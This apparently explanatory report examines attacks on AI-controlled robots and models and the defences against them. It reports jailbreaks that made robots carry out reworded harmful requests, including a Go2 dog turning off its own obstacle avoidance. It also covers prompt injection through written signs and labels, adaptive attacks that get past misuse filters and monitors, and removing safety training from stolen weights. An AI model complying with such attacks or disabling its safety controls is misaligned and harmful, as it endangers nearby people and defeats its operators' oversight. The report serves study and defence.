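The chatbot search did badly on the Jackal largely because its plans misused the robot's commands. RoboPAIR also checks that the robot can run the commands, which suggests that some of the robots' apparent resistance came from attacks that produced unusable output. In a further test, the Go2 turned off its own obstacle avoidance, which the language model could control.

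The simple rewordings worked almost as well as RoboPAIR, and one of them worked on the robot dog in 34 of 35 attempts. A later survey, *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), lists heavy computation and the need for significant access to the model as limitations of jailbreaks. Those limitations may apply to automated searches, but they don't seem to apply to fixed rewordings.

The models are old and the samples are small, so the percentages are weak evidence about robots sold today. The more lasting finding is that the systems usually refused a direct request but carried it out when it was reworded.

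### Prompt injection through the surroundings

An attacker can use prompt injection without being authorized to give the robot orders, because the attacker's text can reach the model through a parcel label, a notice or a web page that the robot reads. The operator's own request may be reasonable.

*CHAI* (Burbano et al., 2025) showed that written signs could change the decisions of vision-language models controlling simulated drones and cars and a small physical vehicle. Unlike adversarial patches, these signs contain words that people can read, so somebody might notice them.

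The damage a malicious parcel label can do depends on what the robot is allowed to do after reading it. If the label can only influence where the parcel goes, it causes a misdelivery. If the same planner can also open doors and enter restricted aisles, the label might cause much more damage. The maker can require an authenticated worker to order those actions, so that text in the camera image is never enough to trigger them. The model can still misunderstand the label, but this requirement limits the consequences.

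### When the same movement is safe or harmful

Even a robot that refused every request with harmful wording could hurt someone. In *Beyond alignment* (*Science Robotics*, 2026), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues argue that robots need safeguards that account for their surroundings. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) illustrates the argument with hot water, which is safe to pour into a mug but not onto someone's hand. The verb, the object and much of the movement can be the same in both cases.

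A text filter checks a request or an answer for harmful content, but a robot's safeguard has to assess an action together with the state of the world, including who is nearby, what the robot is holding and what will happen next. The command "Move forward one metre" contains no harmful content, but it is dangerous if a person is standing half a metre away.

*AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026), which shares an author with the paper, contrasts this with chatbots, whose safety it calls absolute because they should refuse a bomb recipe whoever asks. The contrast is too sharp, because the right answer from a chatbot can also depend on context. Someone who asks for security software may want to protect a network or break into one. Robots do have the harder problem, since the relevant facts may be visible only in the room and may change while the robot is moving.

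Experimental evidence supports the argument. In tests reported by Lindahl (2025), AI models overwhelmingly approved a command for a robot to take away a user's wheelchair, crutch or cane. Picking up a cane is an ordinary task, but taking it away harms someone who needs it.

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) offers a more controlled test. It pairs tasks that need almost the same movement but differ in whether the result is safe, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stove. A robot that fails the dangerous task may just be clumsy, so the test compares its performance on both tasks.

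Researchers fine-tuned four vision-language-action models only on demonstrations of safe tasks, then tested them in simulation on ten pairs of safe and dangerous tasks. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also got better at the dangerous ones. By the end of fine-tuning, the strongest model, π₀, completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones. It reached the point just before irreversible harm in 61% of the dangerous trials, which means that much of its apparent safety came from failing at the last step.

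The researchers then ran π₀ on a physical arm with five groups of tasks and 100 trials per condition, using a soft mannequin in place of a child and harmless substitutes for other hazards. π₀ completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. Neither experiment involved an attacker, and the instructions were plain requests.

According to Penn Engineering's summary, the defences Robey and colleagues propose are explicit rules in the model's standing instructions, safety checks at several stages of the robot's system, and training data that cover safety.

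### Training on attacks and refusals

Adversarial training addresses small changes to inputs. For each training picture *x* with correct answer *y*, the developer searches for the change δ that causes the largest error, and then adjusts the weights θ to reduce that error:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ],

where *L* measures how wrong the answer is. Madry and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a model this way on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs used in the voting experiments on poisoned data. It classified 87.3% of ordinary pictures correctly. When an attacker who knew the weights could change every colour value by up to 8/255, its accuracy was 45.8%.

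That score is poor for a safety device, but many other defences did worse against an informed attacker. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine recently published defences. Seven worked mainly by making it hard to calculate which changes would fool the model. The researchers found other ways to calculate them, and defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not work this way. It protects mainly against the kind and size of change used in training, so a model trained against faint changes may still fail when the input contains a bright patch.

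Developers can also train a robot to refuse dangerous tasks. Chen and colleagues trained on equal numbers of ordinary demonstrations and automatically generated refusals, in which the arm approached the object and then returned to a safe position. In simulation, π₀'s completion rate on dangerous tasks fell from 33% to 4%, while its rate on safe tasks stayed at 36%. On the physical arm, the completion rate fell from 39.6% to 0.4% on dangerous tasks and was 47.4% on safe tasks.

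The remaining failures in simulation were concentrated in pairs that looked or sounded alike, such as handing a baby something safe or something dangerous. The study concludes that the model had partly learned surface patterns. This weakness did not show up in the baby task on the physical arm, which had no dangerous completions in 100 trials. The study did not test the trained refusals against jailbreaks, and Robey and colleagues' 2024 results are a reason to be cautious about how well the refusals would hold up.

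### A guarantee within a fixed distance

Randomised smoothing gives protection that can be proved, unlike adversarial training, which is supported only by test results. The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. The noise shifts each colour value independently, by an amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved how much protection this gives in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

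A small change to the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, and the old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote can't change abruptly. If a share *p* of the copies originally receives the winning answer, then after a change of Euclidean size *r* the share is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ).

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation. The answer is certain to win as long as its share stays above one half, which it does for every change smaller than

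*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*).

If colour values run from 0 to 1, the noise has σ = 0.5, and 90% of the copies agree, the certified radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. A 224 by 224 colour picture has 150,528 values. Changing one of them by half its range is a change of size 0.5, which is inside the radius. Changing two by that much is a change of size √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71, which is outside it. The model might still answer correctly, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will. If the change were spread evenly over the picture, each value could move by only about 0.0017, less than half a brightness step, before the total exceeded the radius.

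A visible patch far exceeds this limit. A 40-by-40-pixel patch covers about 3% of the picture and contains 4,800 colour values. Changing each value by half its range gives a total change of 0.5 × √4,800, or about 34.6, which is 54 times the certified radius. To stay within the radius, the patch could change each value by only about two brightness steps, which would be barely visible. More noise would enlarge the radius for the same level of agreement, but would also obscure the picture and make agreement harder to reach.

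Knowing about the defence doesn't help an attacker who stays within the radius, because the proof covers every such change. In practice, the defender estimates *p* from a finite number of copies, so there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong. The larger drawbacks are lower accuracy and longer computing time. Cohen and colleagues could certify correct answers for 49% of the test pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at a radius of 0.5. Classifying thousands of noisy copies of every frame would be difficult for a robot that has to choose several actions a second.

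Guarantees against patches need a different method. Levine and Feizi, who developed the voting defence against poisoned data, also devised a defence against patches in which a model classifies many small pieces of a picture separately and combines the answers by vote. A patch can corrupt only the votes from the pieces it touches. Like smoothing, this method works better for choosing among a few labels than for producing a continuous movement.

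### Misuse filters on leading models

Chatbot companies usually back up the model's own refusals with filters. An input filter checks the request before the model answers it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Most filters are also trained models, so an attacker can look for wording that gets past both the chatbot and its filters.

How well a filter works depends heavily on whether the tester adapts the attacks to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including filters. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

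Results from the second half of 2026 show large differences between models. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports tests with 1,849 prompts that asked for help with cyber misuse. The leading model with downloadable weights gave a prohibited answer 44% of the time. Every leading closed model did so less than 16% of the time, and the two best less than 1%. In this evaluation, refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure, because most people who ask for security help are defending a system.

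Persistent attackers can succeed more often. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers at the technology company Cisco obtained information related to biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns of conversation. Attack success rates reached 88%, and no model resisted completely. These results mean that a low score on a fixed set of prompts is a poor estimate of what a determined person could obtain. They are consistent with the figures below 1%, because those tests covered a different subject and used a different method.

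Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has automated part of the search for weaknesses. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a comparison between an automated attacker and people who had earned rewards for finding ways past its biological-weapons filters between April and September. The automated system did better in 23 of 24 tests and found weaknesses within 48 hours, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026). The company can now find and fix weaknesses faster, but the filters still had some after months of testing by people, and outsiders with a similar system might find them quickly too.

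Another approach is to look for misuse after the model has answered. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 assess each of its own conversations. The model flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of those labeled high priority, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Anthropic has used the method since June 2026 and says it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

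If one conversation in a thousand were harmful, a million conversations would produce about 780 correct flags and nearly 10,000 false ones, so someone would have to rank the flags before review. The percentages also measure agreement with another classifier, which itself misses some cases. A jailbreak that misleads the model while it answers might also affect its assessment of the answer. Gong and colleagues warn about this shared weakness in robot monitors.

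Filters can also fail for administrative reasons. Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, so no jailbreak was necessary. AppleInsider's *Anthropic pauses advanced AI model release to enhance safety & security* (2026) reports that the company slowed its release of new models in November 2026, partly to make them harder to misuse.

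### Checking the planned movement

For a robot, a text-only filter misses the most important information. Chen and colleagues therefore tested a separate vision-language model that received both the instruction and the camera image and could make the arm hold still. It caught 77% of dangerous tasks on average across seven kinds of hazard and wrongly stopped 10% of safe ones. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard in the test, but none involving property, such as throwing away valuables. It also stopped a third of the safe tasks in the fire category. An attacker who knew about the model could choose a kind of harm that it misses.

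RoboGuard, developed by Ravichandran and colleagues, checks the robot's plan against explicit rules. *Hearing It Right, Doing It Safely* describes its two stages. In the first, a protected language model turns general safety rules into specific ones for the robot's current surroundings. A rule against endangering people might become "do not enter the loading bay while someone is there", written in a formal logic that a computer can check. In the second, RoboGuard enforces those rules when the robot carries out its plan.

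The separation matters because the attacker's request goes to the planner, not to the model that writes the rules. In tests with jailbroken planners, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot executed from about 92% to under 3%. It also remained effective against attacks tailored to it. These results are much better than those of most text filters, but RoboGuard's developers ran the tests, and it can prevent only the hazards that its rules cover.

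Other checkers work closer to the motors. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) adds a final layer that keeps a model's movements within limits set for the particular robot and task. In the paper's tests, the layer did this with little loss of performance and worked with several existing models. Persuasive wording has no effect on such a layer, but an expert has to write the limits, which is demanding even for one task.

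Barez wants safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong, including zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter. Such a zone could stop an arm from striking a child, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent a burn, because boiling water could run across the table while the arm stayed outside the zone. The position paper *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* distinguishes between action safety (obeying physical limits), decision safety (choosing something appropriate to the situation), and human-centred safety (respecting what people intend and expect). Preventing the burn requires decision safety, which a movement limit doesn't provide because it is a form of action safety.

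All these checkers also need accurate information about the room. If a patch causes the robot's only camera to miss a person, RoboGuard may not write a rule to protect them, and a keep-out zone may never appear around them. A sensor that doesn't use the camera image, such as a laser scanner, would still detect the person unless the attacker can mislead it too.

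## How do outsiders gain access to robots and models?

Checking a robot's planned movements does little good if an outsider can send it commands directly. In four 2026 disclosures, researchers took control of robots or reached their data. They mostly used ordinary weaknesses, such as a missing login or a company server that didn't check who owned which robot, and did not poison or deceive a model.

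Access failures can involve authentication, which establishes who is sending a command, or authorisation, which determines what that sender may do. If a hotel gives every guest a genuine key card but each card opens every room, authorisation has failed even though authentication works.

### A robot dog without a login

Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a four-legged robot made by Ghost Robotics. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), an advisory published in July by Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app. One let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi watch its cameras, steer it, manage its sensors and send operating commands, including the emergency stop, without logging in. Another let an outsider with a modified app join the operator's session unnoticed. A third let an attacker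 on the local network disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control.

The attacker has to be on the robot's network, so these flaws alone don't let someone seize it from another country. This requirement offers limited protection because the robot patrols places where intruders may turn up. INCIBE doesn't state how many robots the researchers tested, and it reported no fix. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) still reported no fix as of 4 December. INCIBE had also published three other flaws in the same robot, one of them critical, in an October 2025 advisory, *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025).

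### Credentials that work on other people's robots

Each internet-connected Shark vacuum holds a digital certificate, a file that proves its identity to the maker's cloud service. A researcher who publishes as tokay0 found that anyone with a certificate taken from one vacuum could send commands to others in the same region of Amazon's cloud. The flaw exposed live camera pictures, stored home maps and Wi-Fi passwords. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* reports that tokay0 tested the flaw only on vacuums he had bought.

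He also watched one cloud region for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 serial numbers. Of the vacuums with these numbers, 673,816 sent a reply suggesting that they supported the command feature. He did not break into them, so the figure indicates how many vacuums the flaw might have affected, not how many were hijacked.

*Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) quotes Edwin Shuttleworth of the security company Finite State, who blames faulty authorisation. The certificate correctly identified a genuine vacuum, but the cloud service then let that vacuum reach the others. Shuttleworth adds that several weaknesses, which might each have looked minor alone, combined so that someone who compromised one vacuum could possibly attack a fleet. Testing the vacuum and the cloud service separately could have missed this.

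The researcher reported the flaw on 1 March, and SharkNinja, which makes the vacuums, fixed it on 20 July. The company says it has "completely addressed" the flaw, and the researcher records it as patched. Owners didn't have to do anything because the company made the change in its cloud service.

In February, DJI's servers gave a software engineer an owner's access to nearly 7,000 Romo vacuums in 24 countries. Fortune (2026) reports that the engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, wanted to steer his own vacuum with a game controller and used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with DJI. According to Tom's Hardware, DJI fixed the fault within weeks and paid a $30,000 reward.

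Unitree's G1 is a humanoid robot that costs about $20,000 and weighs about 40 kilograms. In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme showed that someone within Bluetooth range could gain full control of the computer that runs the movements of the G1 EDU version. Laflamme took advantage of a flaw in Unitree's cloud service, which gave a robot's secret key to any logged-in user without checking whether that user owned the robot.

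According to Laflamme's report, quoted in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026), a hijacker could use the G1 robot to spy on people, turn off its collision detection or replace its AI models. An intruder who replaces a model gets what a dishonest data supplier would want, without having to poison any training data. A hijacked G1 could also pass the attack to another one nearby. Laflamme tested this on only two robots in one room, which is weak evidence about how far the attack would spread through a warehouse.

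Unitree added the ownership check in July, about two months after Laflamme reported the problem. The check stops the attack as he demonstrated it, but the remaining flaws are in the robot's firmware, its built-in software. The official record, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), lists versions up to 1.5.2 as affected. As of 28 August, The Hacker News could not verify a fixed version (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. It reportedly blocks the attack, but Modern Robotics & A.I. notes that Laflamme has not checked it.

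This was the second such disclosure in a year. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reported that in September 2025 other researchers had shown how to take over four Unitree models, including the G1, via Bluetooth. They also warned that the attack could spread from robot to robot.

### Rewriting a toy robot's memory

Azdoufal, who had found the DJI flaw, later examined Eiliko, a talking toy robot from Energize Lab. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Verge, reports that he could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the whole active fleet, along with more than 31,000 children's profiles.

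Azdoufal also changed the memory and answers of one robot, which a reporter had bought for the investigation. It told the reporter that their parents had died in a car accident, and in a later test it gave sexually explicit commands. Some safeguards still worked, and the robot advised against getting into a stranger's car. Azdoufal could alter the material the model worked from, so he didn't need clever wording to get past its refusals.

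He said an attacker could change every robot in the fleet at once, but the investigation demonstrated a change to only one robot. Energize Lab would not answer questions about the exposure, so there is no confirmation that it has been fixed.

### Software updates that an outsider can alter

A robot that installs fake software can fall under an outsider's control even if its logins and cloud permissions are secure. Makers can prevent this by digitally signing each update and having the robot check the signature before it installs anything. Taking a robot apart doesn't reveal the secret key needed to forge a signature.

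Unitree relied on encryption to protect its firmware, but outsiders could obtain the key material, so its robots might trust altered firmware, according to *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database. The problem appeared to affect every model Unitree was selling on 26 February 2026. At that time there was no publicly documented way to install altered firmware without the owner's knowledge. The likelier danger was therefore that an owner would install a bad file believing it was genuine, or that a technician or reseller with physical access to the robot would install one.

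### What researchers demonstrated on how many machines

| Robot | Control or access shown | Machines tested | Machines observed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision 60 | Cameras, movement, sensors and operating commands | Not stated | Not stated | None reported |
| Shark vacuums | Remote commands, camera, home map and Wi-Fi password | Two | 673,816 replied in one cloud region | Confirmed by maker and researcher |
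| Unitree G1 EDU | Full control of the movement computer | Two in the test of spreading | No count | Cloud check fixed; firmware fix unverified |
| Eiliko | Stored conversations; one robot's memory and speech | One altered | Data from about 68,000 | Unconfirmed |

None of this is evidence of criminal use. INCIBE lists no exploitation of the Vision 60 flaws. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) found no public evidence that anyone had attacked Shark's customers, and the coverage of the other two robots describes only what researchers did. The absence of known victims is only mildly reassuring, because an owner may see no sign that a stranger is watching through the camera, and any trace is likely to be in the maker's server records, which outsiders can't inspect.

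### What a count of robot flaws measures

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched an open database of flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. It collects already disclosed flaws, so it isn't a random sample of the robots in use. The security company VicOne helped to build it, and VicOne's researchers also organise the group's robot-hacking event, according to a listing on CTFtime, a site for hacking competitions. VicOne's commercial interest in the subject doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a good reason to want detailed rules for choosing and grading the records.

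The group's first analysis covers data up to 16 November. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that 897 of the 1,134 records it assessed, or 79.1%, describe flaws that an attacker could use over a network or from nearby. Only eight describe flaws that require touching the hardware. The flaws in the other 229 presumably require some access to the robot's software, such as an account.

Those figures include drones and AI software. Only 255 records are specific to robots, and 167 of them describe flaws that an attacker could use over a network without logging in or needing any action by a user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255, or 49.8%, compared with 90% for AI software. Some of the remaining 128 may also have been fixed, because a maker can repair a flaw without announcing it.

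The number of records is a poor measure of danger. A rough estimate of the harm to expect from a set of flaws is

Σ *N*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ × *h*ᵢ,

where *N*ᵢ is the number of machines that flaw *i* leaves within an attacker's reach, *p*ᵢ is the chance that someone attacks any one of them, and *h*ᵢ is the harm if they do. Counting records treats this product as the same for every flaw.

Counting entries in CVE, the standard public catalogue of software flaws, can be misleading, as the Vision 60 robot dog and the Shark vacuums show. INCIBE's October 2025 advisory alone contains three flaws in the Vision 60, each with its own CVE entry. The Shark flaw had no CVE number when tokay0 published it in July 2026, and a count at that time would have included no flaws in the vacuums, although hundreds of thousands of them had responded in one region.

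Counts also depend on where researchers look. A maker that welcomes and pays for reports may collect more records than a careless competitor whose robots nobody has examined.

Searching for exposed machines gets closer to measuring *N*ᵢ. Chen, Der and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, scanned all of IPv4, the older range of internet addresses, for systems running the Robot Operating System, a widely used open-source robot framework. Such a scan can find robots that anyone on the internet could contact, but it would miss robots like the Vision 60, which an attacker reaches through local Wi-Fi. It also doesn't measure how likely an attack is.

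### Why stolen weights are hard to recover from

An intruder with full control of a robot can copy any model stored on it. The most capable models have more valuable weights and usually run in data centres, where they are better guarded. Theft of those weights would be much harder to repair than the access failures above, because a model's owner can't change a copy on somebody else's computer. SharkNinja, by contrast, could make an extracted certificate far less useful by changing its cloud permissions.

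Someone who steals a model's weights avoids most of the owner's safeguards. Input and output filters are usually separate programs on the owner's servers, and the thief has no reason to install them. Misuse monitoring fails because the thief's conversations never reach the owner. The stolen copy will continue to run even if the owner closes the thief's account or shuts down its own service.

A copy of a model's weights retains the refusals its developer trained into it, but further training can remove them cheaply. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) spent less than $200 to remove the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, while keeping its general abilities. A thief would still need suitable computers, which are expensive for the largest models. A copy also gives an attacker white-box access, which makes many attacks on the original easier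 to design.

Outsiders can sometimes get a model's weights without breaking into a system. In 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later a copy appeared on a public file-sharing network. Every person or company with an authorised copy is another possible source of a leak.

The size of a model's file helps defenders somewhat because large files take time to copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Copying it out at one gigabyte a second takes about 33 minutes. If the owner limits outgoing traffic from the protected servers to one megabyte a second, the same copy takes about 23 days, which gives staff far more time to notice. The limit must still leave room for the model's ordinary answers, and it doesn't stop someone from carrying out a storage drive.

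### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal a company's model weights. It also defines levels of protection by the strongest attacker each would probably stop, and proposes safeguards for every level.

| Security level | Attackers it should probably stop | Rough scale of the attack |
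|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

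The early steps in protecting a model's weights are fairly conventional: keeping them on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and limiting how data can leave. The highest level, level 5, requires much stricter isolation and specialised hardware. In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach it, and that any company would need help from national security agencies to do so. Isolation is also difficult for a company that earns its money by connecting the model to millions of customers.

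The scale is useful because each level specifies an attacker, but its budgets may become outdated because AI tools can now do some of the work that attackers once had to pay experts to do. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude models found 11 of 21 known historical flaws without hints, and further work in which they found a new flaw in Caliptra, an open-source design for security chips. Defenders can use the same tools, and the maintainers have patched the Caliptra flaw. Even so, a company that could resist a million-dollar attack in 2024 shouldn't assume that it can resist one now.

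Most public information about security at the leading laboratories consists of their own commitments. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced a security standard meant to stop most thieves, including organised criminals. The company said it had put more than 100 controls in place, among them limits on outgoing data and a rule that a second person must approve certain actions. The standard did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. Its aim roughly matches RAND's level 3, but falls short of that level on insiders.

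Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, revised in 2025, recommends level 2 on RAND's scale for models that could give substantial help with serious cyberattacks, and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Linking protection to capability makes sense, but it works only if the company recognises the capability in time and has the protection ready. Such commitments state what a company intends and are poor evidence of what would happen in a real attack.

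### Giving the weights away

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, giving up the same safeguards a company loses when its weights are stolen. They can't filter or monitor what people do with the copies, or recall a model after discovering a problem. In the cyber-misuse tests by Oathout and colleagues, the leading downloadable model gave prohibited answers far more often than the leading closed ones.

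A developer that plans an open release can test the model first and decide not to publish it, while a thief takes whatever is on the server, perhaps before the safety work is complete. A thief may also keep the copy secret and use it against people who don't know it exists. After an open release, defenders have the same model as attackers and can study its weaknesses.

Robot makers have practical reasons to prefer open weights. A model such as OpenVLA can run on the robot itself, so the robot can still plan during a data centre outage, and the model remains usable if its developer goes out of business. But attackers can study the model too, as they do when designing adversarial patches.

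People disagree about how much danger open release adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that open models should be compared with what people could already do using closed models, search engines and other tools. It found too little research to settle the question for most kinds of misuse. This is the right comparison, but the result changes as models improve. We can't infer much about a much more capable model from a release that added little danger in 2024, and nobody can reverse the newer model's release if the estimate of its danger proves wrong.

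Developers can build some protection into the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training. This protection is much harder to remove than trained refusals, although the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Filtering training data also works better for knowledge than for general skills, because a model that can write useful software has learned much of what it needs to write harmful software.

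### Who pays for the remedies

| Failure | Remedy | Who pays | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No login | A login for remote control | Maker, then the operator who manages accounts | Stolen passwords |
| Credentials that reach other robots | Permissions limited to one robot and its owner | Maker | Theft of that owner's credentials |
| Updates that outsiders can alter | Signed software | Maker | A stolen signing key, or a flaw in a genuine update |
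| A hijacked robot that can reach other devices | A separate network for robots | Owner or operator | Commands sent through the maker's cloud |
| Flaws found after sale | Updates for a stated support period | Maker, then the owner once support ends | Owners who don't install updates |
| Theft of weights | Fewer copies, restricted staff access, limits on outgoing data | Model developer | Determined states and trusted insiders |

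Device-level permissions probably give the most protection for the effort. They can stop one compromised robot or account from opening a whole fleet, and the maker can often add them on its own servers. A separate network is useful but limited. It could have kept a hijacked Shark vacuum away from the family's computers, but it wouldn't have prevented the hijacking, because the commands came through the cloud service the vacuum needed to work. Makers can also reduce the damage from any break-in by storing less data, as Shuttleworth recommends. Energize Lab, for example, exposed 13 million conversations that it had kept.

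A security failure often harms people other than those who pay for security. If a laboratory's model weights are stolen, the laboratory loses a valuable product, but what the thief does with them may harm strangers. A robot maker earns most of its money at the sale but has to pay for updates years later. Buyers can't easily reward careful makers, because robots with very different security can look and behave alike in the shop. Product security law can shift some of the cost back to the maker.

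Support periods matter most for expensive machines that last. If a warehouse keeps a robot for ten years and the maker supports it for five, the operator must then replace a working machine, disconnect it from services it may need, or run it with flaws that nobody will fix. Even while support lasts, the operator has to take robots out of service to install updates and check that they still move safely.

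## When can a person take over in time?

Even a robot that outsiders can't access makes mistakes, and its owner often relies on a person to correct them. Whether that person can correct them in time depends on how the work is arranged, how fast the robot moves and how soon somebody notices the problem.

### Approving, watching and waiting for a call

In the strictest arrangement, a person approves each action before the system carries it out. Anthropic recommends that people who let Claude work in their web browser review its proposed actions this way, especially on unfamiliar sites. Because the system waits for an answer, the person doesn't have to respond quickly, but they do have to read every request. If the warehouse robot asked for approval every 20 seconds, its supervisor would face 1,440 requests in an eight-hour shift and would probably start approving them without looking.

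Many people stop approving each action once they know a system. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, which suggests that many of them had switched to watching it work.

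When a person monitors a system, as the test driver of an automated car does, the system keeps acting unless the person intervenes. It does not pause when the person's attention lapses, so it can do harm while they are looking away.

A person can also be on call while the system runs alone, stepping in when it sends an alert. One employee can then cover many machines, but the arrangement fails when the system doesn't detect a situation it can't handle. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, allows for all of these arrangements.

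### A time budget

To override a machine, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and then do it. Each step can fail. A warehouse worker may have their back to the robot. They may see it turn into the wrong aisle and assume that somebody sent it there. They may hesitate because a halted cart will block the aisle, or reach for the wrong control. If the worker has a 90% chance of completing each step they reach in time, the override succeeds only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

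For a moving machine, the time these steps take becomes distance. If *v* is the speed, *t* the time before braking starts and *a* the deceleration, the machine needs

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

to stop. A car at 30 metres a second, a little under 110 kilometres an hour, covers 75 metres while its driver spends 2.5 seconds noticing and deciding. Braking at 6 metres a second squared takes another 75 metres, for a total of 150. If the driver is in a remote office and the video and the command together lose half a second on the way, the car travels 15 metres further.

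| Example | Speed | Time before braking | Deceleration | Distance to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver watching the road | 30 m/s | 2.5 s | 6 m/s² | 150 m |
| The same driver working remotely | 30 m/s | 3 s | 6 m/s² | 165 m |
| Driver busy with something else | 30 m/s | 6 s | 6 m/s² | 255 m |
| Driver watching at half the speed | 15 m/s | 2.5 s | 6 m/s² | 56 m |
| Worker watching a loaded warehouse robot | 2 m/s | 2.5 s | 1 m/s² | 7 m |

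The last row shows that time is limited even with slow machines. If someone steps out three metres in front of the robot, no supervisor can react fast enough, so the robot needs its own sensors and brakes. Speed is usually the easiest term to change, since halving it cuts the car's stopping distance by more than half.

The 2.5-second figure is for a driver who is paying attention. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to take back control at about 110 kilometres an hour when there was no emergency. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and were slower and more variable when they had been reading. At that speed, someone who needs 26 seconds travels about 800 metres before taking over. People respond faster in an emergency, so these times are more relevant to planned handovers, such as the end of a mapped route, than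 to sudden hazards. If designers of planned handovers allow only for the average driver, many people will have too little time.

In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), *Transition to manual*, drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation handed over control. A system that switches itself off as soon as it detects a hand on the wheel may therefore leave the car with a driver who isn't ready to control it.

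### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated system was driving, with an employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

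| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down towards her phone |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Changes the classification repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Still looking down |
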